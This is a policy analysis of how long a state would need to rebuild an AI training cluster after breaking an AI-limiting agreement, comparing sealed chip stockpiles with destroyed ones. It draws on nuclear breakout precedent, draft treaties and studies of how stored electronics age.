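# Breakout time from sealed AI chip stockpiles compared with destroyed ones

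## Sealed stockpiles, destroyed chips and the meaning of breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts to break the agreement that forbids it. The term comes from nuclear policy, where the capability is a stock of bomb material. Researchers who study international agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI) also use the term, but for them the capability is a training cluster, which is a large group of AI accelerators with the network, power and cooling to train one model together. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU.

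States that limit AI would have to decide what to do with accelerators that may no longer be used. They could keep them in a sealed stockpile, switched off and monitored with seals, cameras or inspectors. They could instead require verified destruction, which makes the chips permanently unusable in a way the other parties can confirm. Storage preserves expensive chips for use after the agreement ends, but a state that breaks the agreement could use them too. The security case for destruction therefore rests on how much time it adds to a breakout. That depends on the violator's starting state, meaning the chips, network equipment, buildings, power and chip plants it still has when it breaks the agreement.

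### Why an agreement would leave surplus chips

Most proposals limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Companies bought much of their hardware for runs of that size or larger, which such a cap would prohibit.

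It is hard to predict how many chips would become surplus. The draft treaty still lets companies run existing models, so many accelerators would still have lawful uses, but stricter terms would idle more of them. The surplus could also grow with time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the arithmetic needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, and the parties might lower the cap to keep up. Inspection could add to the surplus too, because the draft requires monitoring for any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, and chips that inspectors cannot safely leave running would have to be off. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training.) An earlier sketch of a chip treaty, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and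 Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), lists storage facilities and elimination facilities among the few places where such chips may be.

### What a training cluster needs besides chips

Unconnected accelerators cannot train a large model, because training divides one computation among thousands of chips that must continually exchange intermediate results. Slow links leave processors idle. Two networks carry this traffic. The scale-up network joins accelerators within one server or rack through very fast links. The scale-out network joins the racks into one cluster through switches, cables and optical parts such as transceivers, which plug in at each end of a fibre link and convert electrical signals to light and back.

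Training depends heavily on the network between chips, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose restricting that network to control training. Inspectors could leave a group of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' text queries, but it could not efficiently take part in a larger training run.

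The cluster also needs a building, a grid connection or generators, and enough cooling to remove the heat the chips produce. Scher and colleagues define "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as well as chips. Technicians then have to install and test it all, and engineers have to get the training software running across the whole cluster. Some of these tasks can be done at the same time, but others can't start until earlier ones are finished. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the total time. If the cluster has to wait eight months for a substation, getting the chips in the first week doesn't make it ready any sooner.

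The worked examples below all use the same reference cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It draws roughly 100 to 150 megawatts (MW), assuming 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of servers, network and cooling. Newer accelerators would reach the same capacity with fewer chips and probably less power. The cluster is modest by current standards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a gigawatt-scale site, several times larger, as the measure of a frontier data centre.

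The reference cluster has a peak rate of about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Training runs achieve only part of their hardware's peak rate, and that share is called utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, somewhat below the 50 percent that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the cluster performs about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and passes their treaty's prohibited threshold in about seven hours. A group of 16 H100s, the largest they would leave unmonitored, would need two years to reach it, even with faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation.

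### Four measures on one timeline

For AI chips, breakout time runs from the first forbidden act, such as breaking a seal, to a working training cluster of a stated size. Time to target compute starts at the same moment and runs until the violator has completed a stated amount of training. These measures correspond to the two kinds of compute threshold that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says an agreement can set, FLOP per second and total FLOP respectively.

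The other two measures concern states other than the violator. Warning time runs from when these states detect a breakout, or preparations for one, to when the cluster works. The response window is the time another state has to act before the violator's gain becomes decisive.

Suppose that in 2030 a state has the chips for a reference cluster in a sealed stockpile. On 1 March it breaks the seals. On 4 March other governments conclude that a breakout is under way. The cluster starts working on 29 June, training begins at once, and on 28 July the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. By 11 August the state has tested the model and copied it to other sites, so destroying the cluster would no longer undo the gain.

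| Measure | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 1 March, first seal broken | 29 June, cluster works | 120 days |
| Time to target compute | 1 March, first seal broken | 28 July, 10²⁶ FLOP completed | 149 days |
| Warning time | 4 March, detection | 29 June, cluster works | 117 days |
| Response window | 4 March, detection | 11 August, gain decisive | 160 days |

The dates are invented. The 120 days match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke reports, around four months. Those builders could use any supplier, so their speed may be a poor guide to how fast a state under sanctions could build.

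Warning time equals breakout time minus the delay before detection, which is negative if other states detect the preparations before the breakout begins. If satellite images had shown new transformers beside an empty hall on 30 January, other states would have had 150 days, more than the breakout takes. If they had noticed nothing until 15 June, they would have had 14 days. The response window is the least exact of the four because governments will disagree about whether the finished model or the first working cluster is decisive.

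Breakout time also depends on the starting point used to measure it. An agreement may forbid a state to touch sealed chips but allow it to build power lines, stock up on transceivers and train technicians. If the state does all this first, its breakout time will be very short when measured from the moment it breaks the seal, though the same breakout might have taken two years from the decision to cheat.

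The end point matters just as much. If the state in the example switched on the first 20,000 accelerators on 30 April while work on the rest continued, at the same utilisation they would complete 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit, by about 15 May. That is about six weeks before the "working cluster" in the definition would exist. For a much larger target, training takes up most of the time. The full reference cluster would need nearly ten months to complete 10²⁷ FLOP, so saving a month on installation would matter less.

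### The term in nuclear policy

Nuclear analysts have argued for years over when breakout starts and ends, but the term usually means the time a country needs to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, sets that amount at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which it calls a significant quantity. The measure became prominent through the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from producing that amount for at least ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), an American official later called breakout time a useful metric for quantifying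 negotiating goals.

A state with enough fissile material for a bomb still needs time to build the weapon. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 put Iran six months from enough material for a bomb and about two years from the bomb itself, and the Arms Control Association complains that people regularly confuse the two figures. Greg Thielmann, writing for the same organisation, proposed also looking at "effective breakout", the time needed to build a credible nuclear force rather than a single bomb. There is a similar gap between having a working cluster and having a model that gives its owner an advantage.

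The starting material made an equally large difference. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet by Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, gives figures for the period shortly before the deal. Iran's roughly 9,000 working centrifuges would have needed six to seven months to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, but only three months from its existing stock of slightly enriched uranium. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* addresses the more general question of how quickly governments with different levels of expertise and technology could build a weapon if they chose to.

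Sealed accelerators resemble that enriched stock because a large part of the work is done before the violator starts. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to produce weapons-grade material. No such figure is available for AI chips, and it would depend on how much of the network, power supply and buildings survived alongside them.

The Arms Control Association concludes that nuclear breakout time measures technical capacity and does not measure intent. Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six in the year after May 2019, as it openly exceeded the nuclear deal's limits, yet the US State Department still judged that it had not decided to build a weapon. Similarly, a short breakout time for chips makes cheating more attractive but is not evidence that anyone plans to cheat.

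### Compute breakout as an open question

Barnett and Scher (2025) applied the idea to AI hardware in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agenda collects about 400 questions, many of them on how the world could halt dangerous AI development. Barnett and Scher define "compute breakout time" as the time an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities. This definition covers more than the time needed to get a cluster working, because it also includes designing and making chips.

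They give no estimates there, but ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip, given different states of their supply chains, and how long a state would need to build a covert data centre, given the capacity it already has. They also ask whether making AI chips in older plants would reduce performance by a factor of 1.3 or a factor of 5, and how far a rogue actor could expand production if it made this a very high priority. None of the questions under that heading covers how long it would take to bring finished accelerators back from storage.

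Destruction comes up later in the agenda, in the part on a moratorium lasting years or decades. Barnett and Scher ask how long breakout time needs to be and how to lengthen it, for example by dismantling the compute supply chain. They mark this as a question for the future that researchers may not yet be able to tackle.

Six months later, Scher and colleagues gave a rough answer in their draft treaty. They concede that existing chips might let a country break out so quickly that others would have little time to stop it. If states decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, they write, rebuilding might take "a decade or more". They nevertheless chose to let the chips exist, in the hope that strong verification and political will would suffice. They show no calculation for the decade estimate, which assumes the loss of the factories as well as the chips. A state that destroyed its accelerators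 but kept a working chip plant, or a friendly supplier, could replace them much sooner.

### Open and secret breakouts

Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* distinguishes legal breakout from technical breakout, either of which can happen without the other. A state breaks out legally when it leaves its treaty commitments, and technically when it gets nuclear weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it.

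An open breakout usually begins with withdrawal. Finke recommends that an AI agreement let members leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements he compares it with. If the departing state kept its chips sealed during those months and then needed 120 days to build the reference cluster, the other members would have about eight months of warning. They would have less if the state used the notice period for lawful preparation. Once the state has left, the agreement no longer forbids anything it does, so breakout time has to be measured from the first act the agreement would have prohibited. Finke chose four months by asking how fast a rival outside the agreement could build a data centre, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead. He did not ask how much warning the remaining members would need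 when a member leaves, and they might well want longer.

A secret breakout gives other states less warning, even if the building work goes no faster. In the nuclear case, the Washington Institute fact sheet calls the use of hidden facilities a "sneak-out" and the slow accumulation of small excesses a "creep-out". It estimates that inspectors would notice an unconcealed violation within about two weeks, but would need at least three months to confirm a concealed one from environmental samples. If a breakout took 120 days, a three-month delay would leave other states one month to respond.

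For AI, Scher and Thiergart expect violators of a training ban to work covertly, spreading one run over many small sites. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips would together have as many chips as the reference cluster, though the long links between them would make training somewhat less efficient. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so each of those sites might escape notice.

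Sealed chips are a poor source for a secret project, because seals and cameras are designed to reveal their removal. A secret violator would do better with chips it never declared, and the time needed to reopen a stockpile doesn't affect how soon it could use those. The one-year figure for Iran had the same gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that the estimate assumed Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones.

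## What storage and destruction each leave behind

Storage can mean a data centre with its power cut or a warehouse of boxed accelerators. Destruction can be limited to the chips or include the plants that make them. Five starting states cover most of this range.

Inspectors can power off a data centre and seal it with the equipment in place. The accelerators stay in their racks, the cables stay plugged in, and the substation and cooling plant remain on site.

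If the chips are stored as complete racks, the owner disconnects the racks and moves them to a monitored warehouse. The scale-up network travels with the accelerators because it is inside the rack. The scale-out switches and most of the fibre stay behind, and the owner may use them for something else.

**If technicians store only loose accelerators, without servers or network equipment,** a violator would need new servers and both networks. Many H100s are a borderline case because they sit eight to a board with the switches that link them. Part of the scale-up network survives if inspectors store these boards whole, but not if the accelerators are removed from them.

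**Chips destroyed while chip plants run.** The violator has no accelerators, but it can make replacements, or a friendly supplier can.

If **the chips are destroyed and chip plants have stopped**, somebody has to restart production before there are any replacements. The delay would depend greatly on whether the plants had switched to phone chips, were standing idle, or no longer existed.

| Starting state | Chips | Network | Building | Power and cooling | Software | Production |
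|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered off in place | All, installed | All, connected | Intact | Intact, switched off | On site, unless inspectors wipe it | Set by other terms |
| Stored as complete racks | All, in racks | Scale-up only | Old hall may have a new user | Parts inside the racks; old site's supply may have a new user | Copies elsewhere | Set by other terms |
| Stored as loose accelerators without network equipment | All, out of their servers | None | Old hall may have a new user | Nothing with the chips; old site's supply may have a new user | Copies elsewhere | Set by other terms |
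| Chips destroyed while chip plants run | None | Scale-out, unless the terms remove it | Usually intact | Usually intact | Copies elsewhere | Running |
| Chips destroyed and chip plants stopped | None | Scale-out, unless the terms remove it | Usually intact | Usually intact | Copies elsewhere | Stopped |

A state that has destroyed its chips may still have more of what a cluster needs than a state that has kept them. Suppose one state holds 100,000 loose accelerators but has given up its data centre, while another has destroyed its accelerators but kept an empty hall with switches, chillers and a 150 MW grid connection. If the second state could get new chips within a few months, it might well have a working cluster first.

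None of the five states removes the software, because copies are easy to make and hide. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the many large models that developers have already published. Software can also improve while the chips sit in storage, depending on the agreement's rules on research.

### Consolidation, power-off and destruction in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2025, gives each party 120 days to find every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller groups might have to move into a larger data centre, and their owners would then use the chips remotely.

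Consolidating chips changes what a violator would start with, even though it doesn't by itself put any into storage. A hundred clusters of 1,000 accelerators, each in a different town, have as many chips as the reference cluster but would be slow to combine. Moving them to one declared site with enough power and cooling does much of that work in advance. Scher and colleagues favour consolidation because other states can more easily watch concentrated chips, and disable them if necessary. Consolidation may therefore shorten a breakout while making it easier to stop.

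They also expect some facilities to need more capacity before taking the extra chips. The fastest frontier data centre that Finke reports took about 120 days to build, which is the treaty's whole deadline. Some accelerators would probably have to wait in racks or crates, so they would be in one of the two warehouse states for a time, though the draft doesn't plan for this.

Each party would also have to submit a register of its chip clusters and update it every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, serial numbers where available, and the "associated interconnects". Other governments could use it to work out which starting state a party was in. As worded, though, it covers only the interconnects that belong to declared clusters, so a party could buy spare switches and transceivers and store them in another building without listing them.

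Under the power-off rule, if the technical body concludes that it cannot verify how a party is using its AI hardware, the party must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved monitoring devices must continually confirm that it stays off. This produces the first starting state, powered off in place. The draft's definition of "AI hardware" covers more than chips, so inspectors could insist that the switches and chillers stay off too. But nobody has to unplug or remove any of it, so the whole cluster stays assembled and a violator could restart it without moving any racks.

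Scher and colleagues present this as an interim measure until verification technology matures. They cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions could be ready within months. They are optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. A powered-off cluster might therefore be used lawfully again after several years, which gives its owner a good reason to keep it in working order.

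The technical body could also impose bandwidth limits like those Scher and Thiergart propose. If inspectors enforced them by replacing the fast cables with slow ones, the result would fall between the starting states. The chips would already be installed and running, so a violator would mainly need to restore the network.

A separate clause covers the destruction of broken, defective and surplus chips. These count as working chips until the technical body certifies that they no longer exist. A party may destroy chips only under supervision and by approved methods, which the draft leaves to an annex. Nobody may salvage or resell the components without permission. Scher and colleagues don't explain the supervision requirement, but it is probably there because a state could otherwise hide its chips and report them as scrap.

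The destruction clause covers only "AI chips", so a party could comply and keep every switch, transformer and chiller, which the treaty elsewhere counts as AI hardware. Since monitored plants may go on making accelerators, the clause leads to the fourth starting state, in which chips are destroyed while chip plants keep running. A negotiator who wanted destruction to lengthen breakout time further could extend the clause to all AI hardware, which the treaty already defines.

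The draft would only partly bring about the fifth state, in which chip plants are stopped as well. It halts production at plants that inspectors cannot track, and mentions a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if smuggling could not be prevented. Even under that ban, a plant could keep making other kinds of chip. States have agreed to go further before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention they declared 97 production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

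No provision of the MIRI draft requires a party to move racks to a warehouse or remove accelerators from their servers. Requiring either step would take a different treaty, perhaps one with the storage facilities listed in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Either step would let governments lengthen breakout time without giving up the chips, which the MIRI draft is not meant to do.

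### Plan A's cold storage

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040. The deal would restrain software but let hardware grow. Forethought's critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, estimates that the world's computing capacity would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

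So much extra hardware would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that countries would then race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. Under Plan A, the two powers therefore threaten to destroy each other's newer data centres if the deal fails. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return roughly to the "pre-deal status quo".

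Countries would keep some compute in cold storage, which would exempt it from that threat. According to Forethought, the stored compute matches pre-deal levels.

| Holder | Share of compute in cold storage | Share of world compute in 2040, before any destruction |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| All others | 12% | 45% |

"Levels" could refer to the amount of compute or only to how countries divide it. If the amount also stayed at its pre-deal level, the stored chips would equal about 1 percent of world capacity in 2033 and 0.01 percent in 2040. The stored chips would hardly matter while the newer chips existed, but would make up most of the remaining capacity once the newer chips were gone.

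Chips in cold storage could still be enough for a breakout. For every million H100-equivalents stored, the United States would hold 800,000 and China 80,000. China would have enough for the reference cluster once the worldwide stockpile passed 1.25 million. Two gigawatt-scale data centres of H100s would hold more than that many.

Forethought doesn't describe the physical form of the storage. The name suggests a warehouse of complete racks or loose accelerators, but a sealed data centre would also fit. The difference would matter a lot after a collapse. Wrecking a data centre removes its building, power supply and network along with its chips, whereas the MIRI draft's certified destruction can remove only the chips. Plan A would also put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. The owners of the stored chips would have nowhere to run them unless the older data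 centres at home had survived with their grid connections.

Replacements would be scarce too, since the threat extends to chip plants. After a collapse, a country might therefore have stored chips but no way to make more, which would limit its breakout to its stockpile. But it would have better software than when it stored the chips. Forethought explains that under Plan A, companies could keep developing new algorithms as long as they published them, while an international consortium decided which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using the banned algorithms almost at once. The MIRI draft would restrict this kind of research, so chips sealed under it should gain less from new software.

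### Reasons for keeping or destroying chips

Scher and colleagues expect breakout to take longer if chips are destroyed than if they are stored, but this depends on algorithms not improving in the meantime. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate they use, a project that requires 100,000 accelerators today would require about 11,000 after two years, and a small hidden stock might be enough.

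Scher and colleagues would keep the chips mainly so that people could go on using existing AI services. Governments would also have a reason to join, since only members could keep and make AI chips, under supervision. Scher and colleagues do not think a longer breakout time is clearly worth "the cost of shutting off all AI chips".

The loss to users is a strong argument against destroying chips that would otherwise be running, but a much weaker one for surplus chips. A sealed accelerator already serves no users, so destroying it deprives them of nothing more. Whether storage justifies a shorter breakout time depends on how long the chips would stay sealed and how much they would be worth afterwards.

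Plan A's case for destruction applies to chips made after the deal. Kokotajlo wants to restore the earlier balance, which would also explain why countries keep a reserve in the old proportions, although he doesn't give that reason in the published highlights of the interview. The reserve would favour the United States. The US lead over China in compute would grow from roughly 2:1 to 10:1 if both sides carried out their threats, and Forethought argues that this would hurt China's chances in the race that followed.

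Storing chips first leaves time to decide about destruction, which can't be undone, but destroying them later may be difficult. Forethought expects great reluctance to destroy data centres and chip plants once they exist, so it prefers to begin with a ban on building more. Sealed chips would be somewhat easier to give up because nobody depends on them day to day, but their owners would still want compensation.

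Chips that inspectors never find complicate both policies. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly from the customer records of Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be 150,000, enough for one and a half reference clusters. They would probably be spread among many owners, so no single state could count on having that many. But if governments destroyed every declared chip, a state with even part of that hidden stock could have the most chips in the world, and other states would have no sealed chips to respond with.

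## How stored accelerators age and fall behind

Sealed accelerators matter in a breakout only if they still work when their owner switches them on, perhaps ten years later. Nobody appears to have published a study of AI accelerators that spent years without power. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and owners have kept almost all H100s running since. The closest evidence comes from military and industrial studies of much simpler chips.

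Failure rates from working data centres don't measure how accelerators age in storage, because they count chips that break while running hot for months. Use repeatedly heats and cools the solder joints and wears out fans and pumps. Storage avoids that wear but allows slower damage, mostly from moisture. Missile engineers have long treated the two separately. For example, the U.S. Army's *Storage Reliability of Missile Materiel Program* (1978) compares operating and non-operating failure rates for each type of part. Running can even protect a chip. *Failure Analysis for the Dual Input Quad NAND Gate CD4011* (Sorensen, 2004) explains that the heat of a working device drives moisture away from the chip inside it.

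### Ageing part by part

**Moisture in packages.** The plastic around a chip keeps out liquid water but lets vapour through. The plastic can absorb up to 0.5 percent of its weight in water, according to *Guidelines for the Long-Term Storage of Components, Subassemblies and Devices* (2014) from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association. If technicians then heat the package quickly in a soldering oven, the water turns to steam and can crack it. Stockpiled accelerators are already soldered to their boards and run far below soldering temperature, so the main risk is to chips that need resoldering during a repair.

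JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, covers the handling of moisture-sensitive parts in J-STD-033. The usual protection is a moisture barrier bag containing desiccant and a card that changes colour in damp air. In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, Smith, Lange and colleagues opened such bags at Texas Instruments after ten years or more and found that no card had changed colour. They report that the desiccant stays active for over 15 years. A loose board is easier to bag than a rack, and a sealed data hall would need dehumidifiers instead. These run on electricity, so an agreement that cut all power to the site would make the chips age faster.

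Casasnovas and White (1997), in *Commercial Plastic Encapsulated Microcircuits for Naval Aviation Applications*, write that the most common kind of corrosion inside a chip's package requires two different metals in contact (usually a gold wire on an aluminium pad), mobile ions such as chloride, and moisture. They examined 92 plastic-packaged chips from uncontrolled storage, on average about 16 years old. Only two had corroded, both 28 years old. Seventeen chips failed electrical tests, but storage may not have caused the failures, because nobody knew whether those chips had ever worked, and nine had wires that crossed because of poor manufacture.

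Sorensen's evidence is better because testers checked the same chips throughout. The US Army stored 1,200 simple logic chips, unpowered, in missile containers at several bases. None had failed after about three and a half years, but by four and a half years corroded pads had caused eight to fail. Seven of the eight came from a group of 300 that had started out on a ship, where the air was probably damper. Sorensen concludes that the chloride was already inside the plastic when the chips left the factory, so dry storage works by removing the moisture.

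Solder bumps, rather than gold wires, connect an H100's main processor to its package, so this kind of corrosion is more of a threat to the small chips around the processor, such as power regulators. An accelerator can still fail if one of those chips does.

**Contacts.** Plugs and sockets corrode in humid or salty air, in exhaust fumes, and in the gases that some packaging plastics give off. The corrosion raises their electrical resistance over years, depending on the plating. Clean, dry air slows it. ZVEI notes that high currents and the friction of plugging in clean a contact. Data links carry very little current, so they rely on good plating, but technicians can often fix a bad connection by unplugging and reconnecting it.

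**Solder and tin whiskers.** Tin can grow hair-thin metal crystals called whiskers, which short-circuit neighbouring contacts. NASA's *Tin Whiskers* reports that they grow even in a vacuum, grow best at about 50°C, and may take years to start growing. NASA's *What are Tin Whiskers* gives growth rates of 0.03 to 9 millimetres a year. At those rates, a whisker would take between three weeks and 17 years to cross a half-millimetre gap.

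Dry storage doesn't prevent whiskers. SAE International's *Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices*, a standard for storage beyond 12 months, doesn't cover whiskers or the slow mixing of metals in plated and soldered joints, because both occur under any storage conditions. Cooler storage slows both, but pure tin can start to crumble below about 13°C. A protective coating on the board slows whiskers but doesn't stop them.

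**Capacitors.** Aluminium electrolytic capacitors, common in power supplies, contain an oxide layer that deteriorates when no voltage is applied, so they leak current when switched on again. ZVEI advises against storing them for more than three years without testing and "reforming" them, which means applying a voltage until the oxide recovers. The US Department of Defense handbook *Storage Shelf Life and Reforming Procedures for Aluminum Electrolytic Fixed Capacitors* (2014) covers this work. Cool storage slows the damage. Solid tantalum capacitors have no known shelf limit, and ceramic ones lose some capacitance, which heating restores.

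Accelerator boards mostly use ceramic and solid polymer capacitors. Teverovsky (2024) tested polymer capacitors at 100 to 150°C, and in humid air at 85°C. Such results are hard to convert into a shelf life at room temperature, and Sorensen (2004) wrote that nobody had yet validated an accelerated test for unpowered storage.

**Thermal interface material** is a thin layer of paste, pad or metal that carries heat from the chip to its cooler. Paste can dry out, and ZVEI finds that cured adhesives and filling compounds become brittle and lose adhesion. This probably takes years in a cool room, but no one has measured it in stored accelerators. If the layer degrades, the chip usually slows down to avoid overheating, and technicians can replace the layer.

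Batteries have the shortest shelf lives. ZVEI gives one to two years for lead and nickel-metal hydride batteries, up to six for lithium-ion, and eight to 15 for non-rechargeable lithium cells, the type that keeps a server's clock running. Cool storage and yearly recharging slow the decline, but nothing stops it. But batteries are easy to replace, and a state could buy new ones before it broke any seals. The start-up code on each board can also be lost, because some memory chips slowly lose the charge that holds their data. The owner would need to keep copies of the code and the tools to reload it.

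**Residue in liquid-cooling loops.** Many newer racks pump coolant through metal plates with channels much narrower than a millimetre. If coolant is left standing in them, its anti-corrosion additives become depleted and bacteria can grow, while draining the loop without drying it leaves a film of liquid that can corrode the metal. Either way, the residue may block the channels, perhaps within months, though that timescale is a guess. Dry air in the room doesn't reach the inside of a closed loop, so technicians would have to flush the loop, dry it and fill it with nitrogen before inspectors applied the seals.

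Most of these faults are repairable, so the rate of permanent chip failures matters more. Smith and colleagues, who are the most optimistic, found no failure mechanism in 56 batches of chips stored for 10 to 21 years below 30°C and 80 percent humidity. But Texas Instruments, which sells these chips, used the results to justify dropping its storage limits. The soldering tests covered only about 480 chips, so they could easily have missed a defect that affects one chip in 300.

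According to U.S. Navy guidance, nobody has proved that plastic-packaged chips can be stored for any particular length of time. Commercial users rarely keep parts for more than a couple of months, so they have little data on longer storage. The J-STD-033 standard does not completely address storage for 10 or 20 years, according to the trade publication I-Connect007.

Whole boards are harder to judge than single chips. The latest revision of SAE International's standard, *Long-Term Storage (LTS) of Electronic Devices* (2025), covers assembled electronics, but ZVEI declines to give a general recommendation for them because the limit depends on whichever part ages first. In a draft standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (2020) similarly notes that different devices within one package can have different storage needs. An H100 package, for example, contains a processor and several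 stacks of memory.

### How many chips would still work

A simple formula estimates how many accelerators would survive:

working chips = N(1 − a)^t(1 − d)

N is the number of accelerators sealed and t is the number of years in storage. The yearly loss, a, covers damage that builds up over time. The share dead at power-up, d, covers one-off damage from packing, moving and the first heating. Nobody has measured a or d for accelerators.

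Sorensen's study offers a rough basis for estimating a. Eight of its 1,200 chips failed in 4.5 years, or about 0.15 percent a year. Outside the group from the ship, one of 900 chips failed, or about 0.025 percent a year. An accelerator has many more parts that can fail. If it contained 50 parts that each failed at this lower rate, and needed all of them, it would have about a 1.2 percent chance of failing each year.

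The table's low case uses a yearly loss of 0.2 percent, with 1 percent of accelerators dead at power-up, and its high case uses 2 percent and 5 percent. All four values are assumptions.

| Years in storage | Working chips out of 100,000, low losses (a = 0.2%, d = 1%) | Working chips out of 100,000, high losses (a = 2%, d = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98,600 | 91,200 |
| 5 | 98,000 | 85,900 |
| 10 | 97,000 | 77,600 |

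Even the high losses wouldn't slow a breakout much. The full reference cluster needs 29 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 77,600 chips left after ten years would need 38. A state that wanted 100,000 working chips at that point could seal about 129,000.

The failures would cause more trouble if they were scattered across servers. Servers usually hold eight H100s each, and with high losses only about 13 percent of the servers would have all eight working after ten years. Technicians would have to find the failed accelerators and move working ones between servers, which would add to the installation work.

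Accelerators could fail much faster in a damp store. At the loss rate of the chips from the ship, about 0.5 percent a year, an accelerator with 50 such parts would have a 23 percent chance of failing each year, and only about a quarter of the stockpile would work after five years. That is probably too pessimistic for modern parts, because Casasnovas and White report that newer moulding plastics contain far fewer of the ions that cause corrosion. Still, it suggests that storage conditions matter more than storage time.

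The formula also spreads the losses evenly over time, whereas none of Sorensen's chips failed for years and then eight failed at one test. Sorensen expected more failures. Good test results after three years may therefore be a poor guide to a stockpile's condition after ten.

The owner could learn more by testing a sample. ZVEI recommends regular checks, with extra parts packaged separately so that the main stock stays unopened. If inspectors allowed technicians to power up 300 randomly chosen accelerators and none failed, the true share of dead ones would probably be below 1 percent. Without such tests, nobody would know how many chips worked until the violator broke the seals. This kind of evidence is slow to collect. Mobility Engineering's *Studies Look at Long-Term Aging of Electronics in Nuclear Weapons* describes a 30-year programme at Sandia National Laboratories, begun in 2006, to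 follow how electronics age inside a nuclear warhead.

### Newer chips and the life of old ones

A chip that survives storage is as fast as it was when inspectors sealed it, but newer chips are faster. Nvidia's specifications show how quickly the gap opens:

| Accelerator | Year announced | Trillion FLOP per second, 16-bit | Power in watts | Trillion FLOP per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
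| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

In four years, performance per chip rose about sevenfold and performance per watt almost threefold. If performance per watt kept rising at that pace, about 30 percent a year, chips sealed for ten years would use roughly 14 times as much electricity as new ones for the same work. A state that had destroyed its chips and obtained replacements would have the new ones.

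Old chips can still be worth running. According to a note by the research firm Alpine Macro, described in *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025), Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch. A sealed accelerator could benefit from similar software updates as soon as it was unsealed.

This evidence is second-hand and comes from a dispute over accounting. The investor Michael Burry accuses technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro thinks such fears are overstated. Both could be right, because a chip can lose most of its market value and still work, which is what matters to a violator.

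Alpine Macro's case rests largely on inference, the work of answering users, where using more old chips can make up for their lower quality. Training is harder with older chips because they have less memory and slower links. A large model must be split across more of them, and they spend more time exchanging data.

### Better algorithms and a shrinking share

A stockpile can gain or lose importance with age, depending on the measure. Better algorithms improve what the surviving chips can train, but the stockpile's share of the world's computing capacity falls as factories make more chips. Better algorithms don't restore that share if everyone has them.

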